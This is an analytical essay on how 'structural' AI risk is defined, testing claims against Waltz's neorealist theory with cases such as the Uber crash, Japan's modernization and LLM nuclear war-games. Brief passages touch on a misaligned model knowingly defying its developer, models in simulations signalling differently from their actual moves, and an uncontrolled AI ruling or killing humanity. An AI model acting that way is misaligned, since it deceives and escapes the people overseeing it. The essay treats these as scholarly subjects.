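In the discussion under Krueger's post, Scott Emmons asked where "structural" came from, since the related work he had seen, in system safety for example, used "systemic". Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "systemic" for threats that emerge when AI becomes part of complex social systems and that no single actor intended. They compare these threats to the 2008 financial crisis, in which many banks made individually reasonable choices that together endangered the whole system.

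Grey and Segerie's category of "systemic" risk includes sudden collapses as well as slow ones. Their small-scale example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Shah and colleagues would exclude it because there was no time to respond, and an engineer might call it tight coupling. Grey and Segerie put races between developers in a separate group of "risk amplifiers", along with accidents, corporate indifference and failures of coordination. A reader who treats "systemic" as a synonym for "structural" will therefore miss the case that Zwetsloot and Dafoe cared about most, in which competition makes people careless. The European Union's AI Act adds to the confusion by using "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models, including misuse.

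Other work has meanwhile kept broadening the meaning of "structural". Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, cites Kilian's work and uses "structural misalignment" to mean that finance, infrastructure, technical capability, productivity and governance are developing at different speeds or under unequal conditions of power. An example would be investors putting money into data centers faster than the centers produce value.

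### One early release under six definitions

One of Kilian's cases shows how much the choice of definition matters. In it, a developer that fears a rival releases a misaligned model before testing it thoroughly. Suppose the model then does serious damage, knowingly acting against its developer's wishes.

| Work | Structure is made of | Must intent be absent? | Condition on time | Lens or category | The early release |
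|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and Whittlestone | Incentives | No | None | Lens | Has structural causes |
| Krueger | Incentives, harm to others that developers ignore | Nobody wants the outcome, but recklessness counts | None | Category | Structural |
| Kilian | Trust, power, incentives and their feedback loops | No | None | Both | Structural |
| Shah and colleagues | Society in a broad sense, interactions, human tendencies | Yes, for people and AI | Slow enough to counteract | Overlapping area, used as a category | Misalignment |
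| Brundage and colleagues | Systems, incentives and environments that AI reshapes | Not stated | None stated | Category | Unintended system behavior |
| Grey and Segerie ("systemic") | Interactions between AI and society | No single actor intends it | None | Overlapping category | Misalignment, amplified by a race |

Clarke and Whittlestone, Krueger, and Kilian classify the case by the developer's reasons for releasing the model, while the others classify it by what the model did.

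Kilian's definition is so broad that it is hard to think of a serious AI harm it would exclude, because some incentive, imbalance of power or lack of trust lies behind almost every one. The claim that a harm is structural is then hard to refute and tells a policymaker very little. It becomes testable if its author says how much the risk would fall if a particular incentive changed. If she blames commercial pressure, but developers would release systems just as early after a large fine had removed the profit from doing so, she is probably wrong about the cause.

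A narrow definition is easier to apply, but almost by definition it puts structural risks outside the laboratories' responsibility. Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy they need, and Brundage and colleagues select those that an auditor can trace to a company. In both cases, the structural risks are largely the ones that a company can't easily fix or answer for. A laboratory that calls such risks out of scope may still deal with the pressure to release early under another heading. The auditing proposal does so by having outsiders judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. The DeepMind plan warns of a race to the bottom on safety and calls for wider agreement on standards to prevent it, but its own technical program covers only misuse and misalignment.

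## Deciding whether a claim explains an outcome or an actor's choice

A claim that blames structure can explain an outcome that many competing actors produce together, or why one of them made a particular choice. "Competition makes AI developers less careful" is true if the typical developer tests less as the number of rivals grows, even if a few test more. "Competition made this developer skip its tests" can be true even if the industry is becoming more careful overall. The two claims need different evidence. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether a theory of outcomes can also explain choices.

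### Waltz's line between the two

Waltz wrote his 1979 book partly to oppose what he called reductionism, which meant explaining what a system does by the properties of its parts. One of his main targets was the theory of imperialism associated with John Hobson and Lenin, which traced the expansion of the European empires to capitalism at home. Waltz objected that strong states had been taking over weak ones long before capitalism. Monarchies, republics and communist states had all fought wars and joined alliances against powerful neighbors, so he looked for the cause in their shared position among armed states with no authority above them.

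Waltz (1996), in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, argues that a theory of international politics explains why states in similar positions behave alike despite their internal differences, while a theory of foreign policy explains why such states behave differently. Explaining those differences in behavior requires examining the states' internal characteristics.

Waltz took the idea from economics. In a perfectly competitive market, many small firms sell the same thing, and an economist can predict what each will do without knowing anything else about it. When a few large firms dominate, each has some choice in how it acts, and economists need a separate theory of the firm. Waltz said his theory drew on markets with a few large firms. He also conceded that outside pressure seldom outweighs a state's internal disposition.

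The leading AI developers are also few. By Waltz's analogy, competition would put pressure on each of them but not determine what it does. An analyst who cites Waltz to show that a developer had no choice is therefore relying on a claim he denied.

### Elman's objection and Fearon's two standards

Colin Elman, whose article prompted Waltz's reply, thought neorealists (scholars who follow Waltz's approach) could explain the conduct of particular states, and saw nothing in the theory's logic to prevent it. He discussed three ways to do this. They could sharpen the theory's concepts, for instance by assuming that states respond to threats rather than to sheer power. They could leave the theory unchanged and accept rough, probabilistic predictions. Or they could add a few facts about domestic politics.

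Waltz answered that threats and motives are facts about individual states, so adding them produces a different theory. He said adding domestic facts would help only if someone could show how they fit with the rest of the theory, which nobody had done. On what the theory leaves out, he said Elman had confused a theory with an analysis. In his view, anyone analyzing a country's foreign policy should look at its domestic politics and use the theory as one tool among many: "Much is included in an analysis; little is included in a theory."

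His position is harder to defend than it looks, because some of the outcomes he wanted to explain consist of foreign policies. A coalition against a strong state exists only if some states decide to join it. Suppose any three of five weaker states would be enough to check a strong one. A theorist who predicts that a coalition will form is committed to at least three of them joining, but the prediction doesn't identify which ones. So a theory of outcomes limits the choices of the states as a group without determining what each one will do.

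In 1998 James Fearon asked what makes an explanation of foreign policy "domestic". The answer depends on how the analyst defines a systemic explanation. If systemic explanations treat each state as a single rational actor, a domestic explanation is one in which internal politics leads a state to a worse policy than such an actor would choose. A stricter analyst might also exclude from systemic explanations every feature of a particular state except its relative power. An explanation that cites a state's ideology or form of government then counts as domestic, even if the state pursues its aims rationally.

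Companies can be sorted in the same way. Suppose a developer releases a model early:

| Why it released early | If the standard is a single rational actor | If only relative power may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer that far behind would have done so | Systemic | Systemic |
| Its founders care more than their rivals about being first, and an early release served that aim | Systemic | Internal |
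| Its sales staff overruled its safety staff, and the company lost by it | Internal | Internal |

Most of the difficulty is in the middle row. One writer can call that release structural because the company responded sensibly to competition, while another can deny it because a rival with different founders would have waited. They agree on the facts but disagree about how much of the company's character belongs in a structural explanation.

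### How a system can shape outcomes without dictating choices

Waltz used selection and socialization to explain how actors who are free to choose still produce regular outcomes. In selection, actors whose policies suit the system prosper while the others decline. In socialization, actors copy the successful ones. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces this reasoning to the economists Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman, whom Waltz's book did not cite. They were responding to evidence that managers do not, and perhaps cannot, calculate the most profitable policy. Enke compared successful entrepreneurs to houseflies that happen to be inside a warm house on a cold night while equally clever flies die outside. Alchian warned that it would be "fatal" to treat the approach as a theory of individual behavior.

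Selection can change an industry without any firm changing its choices. Suppose there are ten AI developers of equal size, five careful and five hasty, and that the hasty ones grow by 50% a year and the careful ones by 20%. After five years, the careful developers' share of the industry has fallen from a half to about a quarter, although none of them has closed or dropped a test. It would therefore be wrong to say that competition had forced the careful developers to become hasty. If some of them then copied their hasty rivals, socialization would add to the effect by changing those developers' choices.

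The usual criticism of the selection argument is that states hardly ever die. Selection works fast in nature because most animals that are worse adapted leave fewer descendants, but Rendall points out that Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands dropped out of great-power competition and survived. States can survive with many different foreign policies. Waltz replied that states still gain and lose power, and that the fittest are more likely to reach the top and stay there. Rendall thinks this is a good reply but argues that it changes what competition selects for. A state that wants to be safe can drop out as Sweden did, whereas a state that becomes a great power has usually taken large risks to get there. Competition for the top therefore favors states that act as if they wanted influence more than security, whatever their leaders think they are doing.

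Rendall also argues that Waltz overlooked selection inside the state. Leaders have to keep their jobs, and a policy that endangers the country may keep them in office. He expects democracies to reward leaders who seek security, because voters bear the burdens of war themselves. The two pressures could likewise conflict in an AI company, for example if investors reward fast growth while staff refuse to work for a company they consider reckless.

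His account defines fitness as *expected* influence, so a state that succeeds by luck doesn't count as fit. Its weakness is that in practice analysts will often infer expected influence from success. The theory also requires traits to last, since competition can't consistently reward a policy that keeps changing. This is a problem for claims about AI developers, which revise their safety policies every year or two. There are also few developers, and they haven't competed for long. A writer who claims that competition has weeded out careful developers should be able to name some that shrank because they were careful.

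### Dafoe's version for technology

Before he wrote about AI, Dafoe applied selection to technology in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and that societies adapt to it. Most scholars used the term as an insult. Historians who study inventions closely find people disagreeing and choosing at every step, and see no independent technological force driving events. Dafoe argued that both sides could be right at different scales. Individuals and groups do choose, but over long periods economic and military competition restricts which choices last. He called this "military–economic adaptationism".

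Dafoe explained it at length in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, and he recommends the interview on his website as an overview of his perspective. Critics of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A society can ignore a new technology as long as its neighbors do. Once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group.

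His main case is Japan. The Tokugawa rulers brought gunmakers under central control and paid them not to make guns, and the country kept largely to itself for about two centuries. In 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within about fifteen years, a revolution had brought in a government determined to learn everything it could from the West. Historians dispute how completely Japan had given up guns, but not the broad sequence of events.

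The Japanese case is good evidence that a society could not stay out of industrial warfare forever, but it explains little about actors' choices. It does not explain why the Tokugawa rulers restricted guns, or why Japan modernized so much faster than China, which was under similar pressure from the same powers. Dafoe admits that few cases are this clear, because most societies anticipate the pressure and adapt before anyone forces them. This makes the theory hard to test, because a society that adopts a technology out of fear looks much like one that adopts it out of admiration.

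The 2015 theory is closer to Waltz than the article Dafoe later wrote with Zwetsloot, in which structure mostly means incentives. Incentives work only on people who notice them, but a society can lose out under selection without noticing anything. But in the same interview Dafoe said that in crises a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room, and gave this as a reason for advising Google DeepMind from the inside. Both views can be true if competition limits which outcomes can last and individuals choose among them. How much choice that leaves is an empirical question, and in Japan's case the choice lasted about two hundred years, partly because Japan is an island.

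### A test on two centuries of technology

If competition between states drives the adoption of technology, adoption should speed up when competition intensifies. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested this for twenty important technologies, including railroads, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two hundred years. Their data contain over 90,000 observations, each measuring how fast a country's use of a technology grew in a year. They asked why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. They explicitly did not try to explain why one country adopts faster than another.

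Their explanatory variable is how concentrated power is in the international system. Concentration is high when a few states hold most of the world's military and economic capabilities, and low when many states are nearly equal. In their model, a government decides how strongly to support a new technology. Firms that would lose from the technology reward the government for holding back, while consumers reward it for going ahead. The government may then face a dispute with another state. If the two are closely matched, neither backs down; otherwise the weaker one does. Technology makes a country stronger, so the government gains most from it when closely matched opponents are common.

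Suppose a possible opponent's strength is equally likely to fall anywhere from −2 to 2, and both sides stand firm only if their strengths are within half a point of each other. For a country in the middle of the scale, one opponent in four is that close. If power is more unequal and the scale runs from −4 to 4, only one in eight is. A small increase in strength then affects half as many disputes, and the government would gain half as much from overruling the firms that want the technology kept out.

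Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, a relationship that statisticians call Granger causality. This shows which change came first, but a third factor, such as a major war, could have caused both. The dataset has 90,000 observations, but the world has only one level of concentration in any year. For this question, the observations amount to fewer than 200 yearly values, which mostly change slowly.

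Milner and Solstad also describe another route from concentration to slow adoption. When a few states dominate, they can more easily agree to withhold technology from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. Both routes work through the international system, but in the first the followers lack the motive to catch up, and in the second the leaders stop them. The finding is little help in explaining a race between two great powers, as the Cold War example shows. Milner and Solstad treat the Cold War system as highly concentrated, with less pressure on *most* countries, but the pressure on Washington or Moscow could still have been intense. Explaining their conduct requires evidence about those two states.

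### The same crisis with different players

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used language models as leaders, so he could swap one actor for another and run events again, which is rarely possible with real history. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the heads of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a real action, which didn't have to match. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

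The models behaved very differently. Each played twelve games against the other two models; Claude Sonnet 4 won eight, GPT-5.2 six and Gemini 3 Flash four. Payne also cites an earlier study he co-wrote, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In that study, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly reduced their payoffs. A theory based only on the payoffs would have predicted the same conduct from both.

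Payne's nuclear games are weak evidence that actors matter more than situations, because a deadline reversed the ranking of Claude and GPT-5.2. His percentages imply that Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of the six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of the eight with a deadline. Neither the model nor the situation alone explains these results. Win rates also miss some structural effects. One side's win is the other's loss, so a condition that made every model more violent would leave the average win rate at a half.

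None of the models ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. Payne's design may have produced this pattern, since he wrote the scenarios and the rules for winning, or the models may share it because they learned from much of the same text. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same models under rules that reward compromise.

Simulations of this kind can't answer some structural questions. No game had an authority above the two players, so we can't tell from the results how much difference one would make. There was also no selection, because a model that lost was neither eliminated nor replaced by a copy of the winner. Real governments also have ministers, generals and voters who may stop a leader. Payne himself thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against how people are known to reason.

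### The Uber crash, explained twice

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had switched off an emergency brake and, some months before the crash, had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the remaining operator was distracted by her phone.

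To explain the choice to switch off the brake, an analyst needs to know what Uber's engineers believed, who was pressing them and what they expected to happen if they refused. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the engineers wanted to impress a new chief executive. The analyst can check this explanation against other companies testing cars at a similar stage and under similar commercial pressure. If those companies left the brake enabled and kept two people in each car, the cause was something specific to Uber.

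Now suppose she wants to explain why the industry tests cars on public roads with few precautions. A single crash provides almost no evidence about this. She would have to count, for example, how many companies put only one operator in each car. If one company in six did so before a competitor announced a launch date, and five in six did so a year later, competition would explain the increase well. It would still not explain why the sixth company did not, or why the car that killed someone belonged to Uber.

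Zwetsloot and Dafoe's reading falls between these two. For the engineers, the new chief executive's expectations were part of the situation, and other engineers in the same team might well have given in to them. For someone comparing companies, those expectations are a peculiarity of Uber. The explanation is internal by both of Fearon's standards if switching off the brake was a bad decision for Uber as a company. It seems to have been, since Uber suspended its road tests after the crash and sold the self-driving unit in 2020. So calling the explanation "structural" means little here until the analyst says whether the actor is the engineer or the company.

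The industry's later history doesn't suggest that competition selected for haste, either. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, a year after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian along a street. Both companies had other reasons to give up, including the cost, so the two cases prove little, but anyone who claims the market rewards carelessness has to explain them.

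### Spotting the slide

A claim shifts from one kind of explanation to the other when its evidence is about outcomes and its conclusion is about an actor's choice, or the reverse. Averages, trends and counts are evidence about outcomes, while motives, internal documents and the options a particular actor had are evidence about choices. "Developers are in a race, so this company had to release its model" uses evidence about an outcome to explain a choice, and the words "had to" are often a sign of this shift. "This company released early to beat a rival, so the industry is racing to the bottom" uses evidence about one company's choice to draw a conclusion about an outcome.

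More evidence can fix some claims of this sort. To explain one company's early release by the race, a writer has to show that nearly every developer in a similar position released early, or that those that waited were badly hurt by it. To extend a claim about the company to the industry, she has to show that others did the same, and that the industry would have been about as careless if this company had waited, which is the single-actor test. Without such evidence, the race supports only a claim about developers in general, and the company's motive supports only a claim about that company.

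## Checking a claim against Waltz's definition of structure

Waltz's definition of structure is the strictest of those that writers on AI have borrowed, because he designed it to leave almost everything out. In the fifth chapter of *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he says that a system consists of interacting units and a structure, which is the arrangement of those units. He describes the arrangement in three parts: the principle that orders the units, the functions that different units perform, and the distribution of capabilities across them.

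### The three parts

The ordering principle is either hierarchy or anarchy. A country is a hierarchy inside, because some offices have the right to command and others have a duty to obey. A court can overrule a minister, for example, and a minister can dismiss an official. Relations between states are anarchic, because no state has that right over another, however strong it is. Waltz assumed only that states want to survive, and inferred that each will try to look after itself, which he called self-help, because it can't rely on anyone else to do so. As Ruggie explained in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* (1983), a long review of Waltz's book, a state considering an agreement first asks whether it would be left exposed, and only then whether the agreement's aim is worth having.

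Functional differentiation, the second part, concerns the jobs that units do. Inside a country, a legislature, an army and a tax office do different jobs and depend on one another. States all do roughly the same jobs: each makes laws, raises taxes and runs its own defense. Self-help keeps them alike, because a state that handed its defense to a foreign specialist would depend on that specialist for its security. Since this part doesn't vary among states under anarchy, Waltz dropped it from the definition of international structure, leaving two of the three parts.

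Waltz knew that companies and international organizations matter, but he argued that states set the terms on which these bodies operate and rewrite them when something important is at stake. He also asked readers to guess which would still exist in a century, six states including the Soviet Union and Uganda, or five companies including Ford, IBM and Shell. He bet on the states. The Soviet Union dissolved twelve years later, while those three companies are still in business.

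The third part is the distribution of capabilities. States do the same jobs with very different degrees of success, and Waltz ranked them by how capable they are. He wanted to exclude facts about individual states, and a state's capability is such a fact, but he argued that the distribution of capabilities across all states is not. Suppose five states have capabilities of 10, 9, 3, 2 and 1, so that there are two great powers. The structure stays the same if the first two swap places, but it changes if the third grows from 3 to 9, because there are then three great powers.

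Waltz was not consistent about what to call a change in the distribution of capabilities. In 1979 he called it a change *of* system, as a move from anarchy to hierarchy would be. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he listed changes in polarity and weaponry together as changes *in* the system, and kept "change *of* system" for changes that would make international politics as we know it obsolete. A new great power and a new weapon still have different standing in his theory, because the distribution of capabilities is part of his structure and weapons are not, but a reader of the later essay alone might miss this.

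### Why a new weapon belongs to the units

Waltz's definition of structure leaves out ideology, forms of government, technology, and whether states are on friendly terms. It also leaves out alliances, so a world of five great powers still has five when they form two opposing blocs. He excluded these things because a structure that changed with every new ruler or weapon couldn't explain why wars and balances of power recur. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, he grants that in reality everything is related to everything else, but says that a theory isolates one domain in order to think about it.

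Under Waltz's definition, a weapon is an attribute of the states that have it. Waltz wrote in his 2000 essay that big changes in transport, communication and war fighting strongly affect how states interact, but happen at the level of the units. He thought nuclear weapons were the greatest such change in modern history, and perhaps ever. They decisively changed how some states provide for their own security, and possibly for that of others, but left the international system anarchic.

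Nuclear weapons are the natural precedent for AI. They can destroy whole countries, yet they left every part of Waltz's structure more or less unchanged. They did not create an authority above states. They did not produce a new kind of unit either, since the governments that acquired them went on making laws and raising taxes. Waltz also denied that they changed the distribution of capabilities much. In his 1979 book, he pointed out that the world already had two dominant powers in the late 1940s, when the United States had few bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Britain and France later built their own without becoming dominant powers.

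Critics see this as a weakness. An article published by E-International Relations argues that neorealists can't account for the absence of great-power war since 1945 without mentioning nuclear weapons, and that they then have to explain how something at the unit level could restrain states so completely. Waltz never claimed that structure explained everything. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, an essay from the end of the Cold War, he said that the bipolar structure and the nuclear weapons that some states had combined to keep a troubled peace. The critics are right that the theory therefore explains less than it might seem to. But this doesn't show that the bomb was structural, only that some of the most important causes in world politics aren't.

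The same goes for AI. A harm that fails Waltz's test may still be worse than any that passes it.

Nuclear weapons are an imperfect precedent for AI in one respect. They add to a state's military strength but not its economic output, while AI may do the work of millions of people. If it does, it will directly increase a state's economic capabilities, so it is more likely than nuclear weapons to change the distribution of capabilities, the third part of Waltz's definition.

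### Two attempts to widen the definition

Ruggie's main objection was that Waltz had dropped the second part of the definition, the differentiation of units, because he misread it. Waltz took differentiation to mean that the units differ from one another. Ruggie said the sociological term refers to the basis on which they are separate. Medieval Europe had no central ruler, so by Waltz's account it was an anarchy. But several lords could hold partial rights over one piece of land, and a ruler in one country could be another ruler's vassal for some of his estates. Ruggie repeats a historian's example of a king of France who might write on the same day to the count of Flanders, who was his vassal; the count of Luxembourg, a prince of the German Empire who drew a French pension; and the king of Sicily, a sovereign who was also a prince of the French royal house.

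Modern states have exclusive authority inside their borders. Ruggie called the shift from medieval to modern authority the most important change in international politics in a thousand years. He said Waltz's model couldn't describe it, because the system was anarchic both before and after, and the difference wasn't one of relative power. If differentiation stays in the definition, a similar change in the future would count as structural. For example, a data center in one country might run a model that is subject to another country's export rules and owned by a company whose terms of use limit what the local government may do with it. If arrangements like that spread to policing and defense, authority would begin to overlap as it did in medieval Flanders.

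Defenders of Waltz can reasonably cite Markus Fischer, who argued in 1992 that medieval lords, whatever they said about Christian unity, fought, made alliances and seized territory much as Waltz would expect of states. If he was right, the change from overlapping to exclusive authority affected conduct less than Ruggie thought. Other scholars disputed Fischer's reading of the evidence.

Ruggie also objected that Waltz's theory explains how the system reproduces itself but cannot explain how it might become something else. Waltz had borrowed much of his approach from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought a society could be transformed by its "dynamic density", meaning the quantity, speed and variety of dealings among its members. Waltz put such dealings outside structure. To show what this misses, Ruggie used North and the economic historian Robert Thomas's account of Western Europe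 between 1300 and 1700, in which growing populations and widening markets put pressure on the old rules of property, rulers in need of revenue rewrote them, and the modern state emerged from the process. In 1989 Ruggie asked how much of the continuity people see in world politics is an artifact of the theory they use to look at it.

Replying to his critics in 1986, Waltz accepted that whatever transforms a system starts in its units, but he didn't think this was a reason to count the units' dealings with each other as part of the structure. Ruggie warned that nobody could simply project the medieval story forward, and he tentatively found that the growth in global dealings had so far adjusted the system of sovereign states without breaking it.

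Barry Buzan, Charles Jones and Richard Little made the proposal that matters most for AI in *The Logic of Anarchy* (1993). They accepted Ruggie's point about differentiation and added "interaction capacity", meaning how much the available transport, communication and organization allow units to do to one another. The Roman and Han Chinese empires had no authority above them, but neither could send an army to the other, so anarchy between them had almost no effects. On this view, structure affects units only when they have the means to affect one another, such as ships, railways or missiles.

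AI could raise interaction capacity a great deal. The world's roughly 190 states form about 18,000 pairs. Suppose ten states can mount serious cyberattacks on anyone. Then in about 1,800 pairs, or one in ten, at least one side can attack the other. If cheap AI tools gave every state that ability, the same would be true of all 18,000 pairs. Waltz's structure would not change, because the system would still be anarchic and have the same great powers, but small countries would be in much more danger.

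Waltz would treat the cyber tools as attributes of the states that own them. But he argues that the distribution of capabilities is not a fact about any one state, and by the same reasoning neither is the general ease with which states can reach one another. He would still have had a practical reason to leave this out of his theory, because including it would make it hard to justify excluding other system-wide facts, such as shared norms, which Buzan, Jones and Little do include. They also place interaction capacity at the level of the system but separate from structure, so a writer who relies on them can say that AI changes the international system, but not that it changes the structure.

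### Could AI end anarchy?

AI could replace anarchy with hierarchy if one actor came to rule the others, or if machines enforced agreements that states can't enforce now.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give a prominent version of the first possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry that the first state to have it could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, for instance by finding every rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers. The rivals' fate would then depend on that state's will. They compare such a state to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs.

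Even a monopoly on power is a fact about capabilities. Hierarchy also requires that some actors command and others obey. The United States had no serious rival after 1991, but it did not acquire the right to command France or India. Spain, by contrast, went on to govern Mexico for three centuries. Its weapons made the conquest easier, but hierarchy began when it appointed officials and collected taxes. Waltz said that a state is sovereign if it decides for itself how to cope with its internal and external problems, which gives a workable test. If AI makes one state dominant and the weaker states still decide for themselves, even fearfully, AI has changed the distribution of capabilities and left anarchy in place. Hierarchy has replaced anarchy between them and the dominant state if they take its orders.

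The test works equally well when the dominant actor is an AI system that no government controls. There would be a hierarchy with the system at the top if it ruled, and no units left to arrange if it killed everyone.

Automated verification seems a more hopeful way out, but its effect still depends on enforcement. Suppose two states agree to limit the size of the AI models they train, and one could gain 10 by cheating but would lose 15 to sanctions if caught. When the chance of detection is 50%, the expected loss is 7.5 and the state cheats. If better monitoring raises the chance to 90%, the expected loss is 13.5 and the state complies. But there is still no authority above the states to impose the sanctions. They depend on governments that may prefer to look away, and if those governments follow through only 60% of the time, the expected loss falls to 8.1 and the state cheats again. North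 Korea's nuclear program went roughly this way. International inspectors found discrepancies in its declarations in the early 1990s, it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Other states knew a good deal about what it was doing but did not stop it.

Automated *enforcement* would go further. Hendrycks and colleagues propose firmware on AI chips that reports where the chips are. A stricter, hypothetical version would lock the chips so that they could not run a very large training job unless every party to a treaty had approved it. The states would have created an authority above themselves, at least for this one purpose, if no government could override the lock. But if a government could remove the lock or make its own chips, the agreement would be an ordinary treaty with unusually good enforcement. Waltz treated anarchy and hierarchy as the only two types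 of structure while admitting that real societies mix them, so he would probably still have called a world with one such lock an anarchy.

Waltz also argued against building a central agency to govern states. The agency would need the means to control its members, and could get those means only from them. The more powerful it promised to be, the harder the members would struggle to control it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own dangerous nuclear facilities and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union expected the authority to have an American majority and rejected the plan. An automated enforcer might weaken Waltz's claim that the agency would depend on its members, because once built it might not need their troops or money. The struggle for control would, if anything, intensify, since governments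 would fight over who writes the software and who controls access to it.

### Could companies become units?

Some AI companies may come to do things that only governments used to do, such as defending national networks or deciding who may have a dangerous capability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several "AI Manhattan Projects" that large corporations are financing. Companies taking on such functions would not easily change the structure as Waltz defines it. A company that obeys a government is not a unit of the system, and the American government asserted its control in 2026 when it became the gatekeeper for its own AI industry. A company that escaped all governments and raised its own taxes and army would be doing what every state does, so Waltz would have counted it as one more state. The second part of his definition, which concerns differences in the units' functions, would still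 drop out.

The East India Company came close to this. It taxed Bengal from 1765, waged wars, made treaties, and at one point kept an army about twice the size of Britain's. It held its powers under a British charter, and after the rebellion of 1857 the British government took over its territories. The episode supports Waltz's view that states take power back when the stakes are high, although Britain took about a century to do so.

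Real differentiation would require a company to perform a state function for many states that could no longer do it themselves. For example, twenty governments might depend on a single foreign firm's AI for cyber defense and have let their own skills lapse. Waltz expected states to avoid such dependence, and great powers are the best able to avoid it. Ruggie would see this dependence as a change in the basis on which units are separate. Deciding between Waltz and Ruggie would mean checking whether the United States or China had come to rely on an outside body for a security function it couldn't take back, because what happens to small states has little effect on Waltz's structure.

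### What passes

The remaining possibility, a redistribution of power among the great powers, is the most likely way for AI to affect Waltz's structure. *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Lin-Greenberg, summarizes the general realist view that technology matters to the extent that it shifts power.

Most harms that writers list as structural AI risks don't change any of the three parts of Waltz's definition. But a harm can also be structural if it happens because states are in an anarchy. We can check this by imagining an authority over all states that could enforce agreements, and asking whether the harm would remain. The monopolies, displaced workers and lost privacy in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article can all arise inside a single country with a working government, so they fail this test, as the Uber crash does. Two of the article's other worries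 pass, because an effective world authority would remove much of the reason for a state to strike early out of fear for its hidden missiles, or for states to rush to break into each other's networks.

Even these claims pass only in a limited sense. Anarchy has lasted for centuries, so it can't explain why a danger is greater in 2026 than it was in 2016. The cause is usually a new technology, and Waltz treated technology as a feature of the units, not of the structure. An analyst can say that anarchy *allows* an AI arms race, but to explain why the race began now, she needs a cause from outside Waltz's structure or evidence that capabilities have shifted among the great powers.

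Only a few claims therefore qualify, and all of them concern events that would be enormous: that one state or AI system might end up ruling the rest, that AI might raise or ruin a great power, and that states will race or fight because nobody can hold them to an agreement.

### Anarchy on its own in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their account of competition between states with the words "In an international system with no central authority". They go on to say that states must look after their own security because threats can emerge unexpectedly and help from others is uncertain. This matches the first part of Waltz's definition almost exactly. They don't mention the second part. They touch on the third by saying that states seek to preserve their relative power, but they don't say how many great powers there are or what would follow if the number changed.

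Anarchy does matter to their argument. They expect that if any state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the effort with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. With no authority above states to appeal to, a worried state would have to act for itself, which is self-help in Waltz's sense.

Anarchy doesn't explain whether the standoff would hold. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it would because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, and they suggest keeping it stable by moving data centers away from cities, making them more transparent to rivals and agreeing in advance on how a conflict would escalate. These points concern technology, geography and communication, all of which Waltz left out of his definition of structure. If engineers learned to spread a training run over hundreds of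 hidden sites, the standoff could collapse while anarchy and the number of great powers stayed the same. Nuclear deterrence, the model for the idea, also depended on a weapon in Waltz's account. The case for calling the standoff structural would be stronger if it were based on payoffs, since the argument depends on what each side expects to gain by racing and lose through sabotage.

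## Checking for a change in the distribution of power

Waltz summarized the distribution of capabilities by counting the great powers, and scholars call that number the polarity of the system. A unipolar system has one state without an equal, a bipolar system has two great powers, and a multipolar system has three or more. AI would change polarity if it made a country a great power or removed one from that group. Even a large shift in capabilities may not do this. If the United States and China are the only great powers and AI doubles the American lead, both may keep that status.

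The test also needs a starting point, which scholars disagree about. In 2019 John Mearsheimer thought the world was moving from unipolarity to multipolarity. In 2023 Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that the United States was still the only pole, though weaker than before. In a 2026 book, Randall Schweller described the system as "unbalanced bipolarity", like the one between 1945 and 1970. By Schweller's count, AI can't turn China into a second great power, because China already is one.

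### Does the number of powers matter?

Waltz thought that two great powers were safer than several. With only two, each knows which state threatens it, watches that state closely and matches its gains quickly, because no other state will. When there are more powers, each may leave this to another, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union did while Germany rearmed in the 1930s.

Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer had argued the opposite in 1964. Five great powers form ten pairs, so more pairs could quarrel, but each power has to spread its attention over four others and can't put everything into one feud. Dale Copeland thinks bipolarity becomes dangerous when one of the two powers starts to decline, since the declining power has only one rival to defeat. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found that polarity of any kind has only a weak statistical link with war. There are few historical cases for settling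 the matter. The Cold War was the one long bipolar period in modern times, and both sides had nuclear weapons for most of it.

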